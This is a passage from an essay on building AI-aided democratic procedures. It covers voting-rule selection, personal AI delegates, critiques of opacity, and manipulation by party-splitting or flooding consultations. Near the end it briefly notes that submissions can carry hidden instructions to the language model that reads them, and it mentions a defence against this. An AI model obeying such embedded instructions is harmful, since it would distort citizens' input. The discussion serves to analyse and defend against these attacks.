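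The usual protection is to require a larger majority for changing the rules. Gafni doubts this works, because whoever controls budgets and appointments can often make the requirement ineffective in practice. An outside body that keeps the weights fixed for several years may be safer.

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose using the votes themselves to choose the voting rule. Their method splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and picks the rule whose two results differ least. They see this partly as a safeguard against powerful people changing the rules for their own benefit.

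In the earlier example of a basic income (A), a payment for the poor (B) and no change (C), such a method would choose the Borda rule over majority comparison, and therefore B over A. A beats B by 51 to 49, but if the 100 adults are split into equal halves, one half always has at most 25 people who prefer A to B, so A can never have a majority in both. The Borda rule ranks B first, A second and C third in both halves in practically every split. Choosing B is reasonable if a majority of two people seems like an accident of who answered. If all 100 adults answered, though, the country really does have that majority, and consistency is a poor reason to overrule it. The regress also continues, because someone has to draw up the list of candidate rules.

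### One shared model or a delegate for each citizen

A country could give each citizen an AI delegate instead of building one model for everybody. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes that each delegate learn its owner's political views, read every bill and vote on it. Owners would decide how much freedom to give their delegates and could step in at any time. Nobody would need the bundle rule, and people who never vote could take part if they were willing to set up a delegate.

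Lavi discusses three dangers that better technology wouldn't remove. First, the public may be manipulated or act rashly, so basic principles would need a separate, harder procedure. Second, digital votes threaten privacy. Lavi replies that banks and armies manage their security risks, and that people now care less about political anonymity. But Lavi overlooks that secret ballots protect voters from coercion. An employer or a violent spouse could demand to see how someone's delegate votes. Third, those in power would have to set up the system and then step aside. Lavi admits that this is close to a paradox and answers only that a system nobody develops will certainly never be used.

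The public website *Habermolt* offers some evidence on how delegates behave. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join discussions on its own. Agents write and rank statements, and a method based on pairwise majorities picks the winner. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Where agents lacked information about their users, the opinions seem to have reflected the language model's own tendencies.

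The right to object is worth little if people have to monitor their agents to use it. Users could correct anything their agent had said, but of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction changes only what the agent does in future, so its earlier contributions stay wrong unless the user finds each one.

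Equal numbers of delegates don't guarantee equal influence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents divided a budget among four priorities. It measures influence by how close the group's final budget came to the budget wanted by the person the agent represented. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures, and when they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, so a citizen's power could depend on which model they can afford.

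In a second experiment, 746 Americans tried three procedures. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they took part in a discussion with AI agents themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent in their place, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. On a questionnaire about fairness, sending an agent did not differ significantly from taking part. Both procedures changed people's own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when they sent an agent. These results favour sending an agent over using a single AI, but each person was the only human in the discussion, and nothing depended on the outcome.

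Delegates also don't remove the need for an aggregation rule, and if they vote bill by bill, their decisions can be as inconsistent as people's.

### Lazar and Manuali's objections, and some replies

Lazar and Manuali's central objection to using language models in formal decisions is that the losing side has less reason to accept the result. After a majority vote, the losers can see how the votes produced the outcome. When a language model writes the consensus, nobody can inspect the procedure, repeat it reliably, or rule out that the model's bias or outside interference affected it. Lazar and Manuali add that summaries by language models tend to miss rare but important points, such as a few people's warning that a policy would badly harm them.

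Even a delegate that predicts its owner perfectly works from preferences the owner already had, while people who meet opponents face to face sometimes change their minds. Taking part in politics is also valuable in itself, and people miss that when a delegate does it for them. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that a lack of policy ideas holds democracy back, so they expect little from AI-written compromises once real interests are at stake.

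The objection about opacity is strongest when a language model does the aggregating. A builder can avoid this by using the language model to help people express and translate their views, and an ordinary published program to count the results. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) similarly suggests that an explicit algorithm may be preferable when legitimacy matters, even if it performs less well. With a published program, anyone could recount a policy model's result, although they would still have to trust the language model's reading of what people wrote.

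The objection about participation depends on what the delegate replaces. Sending a delegate is a loss compared with attending a town meeting, but it may be a gain compared with not voting or with choosing one party every four years. Lazar and Manuali grant that politicians often represent people poorly and that the experiment is worth running. The reply that users are satisfied is weaker. Lazar and Manuali point out that participants in such studies behave like jurors, calmly discussing matters that hardly affect them, and this is true of the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues.

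The disagreement is narrower than it looks for most policy models. Lazar and Manuali see a useful role for AI in informal debate, which includes using a model to show a parliament or a newspaper what different groups want. They would exclude it from formal decisions, which would rule out a model whose output binds a legislator's vote, as Gaitana's makers intended.

### Founding parties and flooding consultations

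Once people know the weights, they can try to exploit them. Giving every party equal weight rewards founding new parties and splitting old ones. The Synthetic Party's founders used about 200 parties. In a collection of that size, someone who registered ten more and had a language model write their manifestos would control almost 5% of the total weight.

Weighting parties by votes removes this incentive. A builder who wants to give minor parties more weight than their share of the vote can count only parties that existed before the project was announced, or require each party to collect signatures from a minimum number of people, with each person allowed to sign for only one party.

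Fake submissions can also reverse the result of a consultation. Suppose 600 people write in favour of a policy and 400 write against it. An opponent who submits 201 letters under invented names changes the result to 601 to 600 against. Software can remove identical letters, but the opponent can use a language model to word each one differently. Removing duplicates also undercounts honest campaigns, because 5,000 people who send the same letter would be counted as one. Checking identities solves both problems, but people can then no longer respond anonymously.

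A better safeguard is to let anyone submit proposals and reasons, as often as they like, but to take the weights from a random sample of people whom the organisers invite. Sending more submissions then adds no weight to a view. The submissions can still carry hidden instructions to the language model that reads them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* investigates a defence that combines detecting such instructions, converting opinions into a structured form, and training the model further.

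Anthis and colleagues suggest giving personal delegates speaking budgets, such as ten contributions that an agent can make at any point. Nobody has yet tested how this affects the outcome, and the limit wouldn't stop an agent from writing long contributions or refusing to compromise.

Builders can also cheat by trying several weightings and keeping the one whose answers they like. Publishing the constituency, weights and rule before collecting preferences makes this much harder and lets outsiders recalculate the result.
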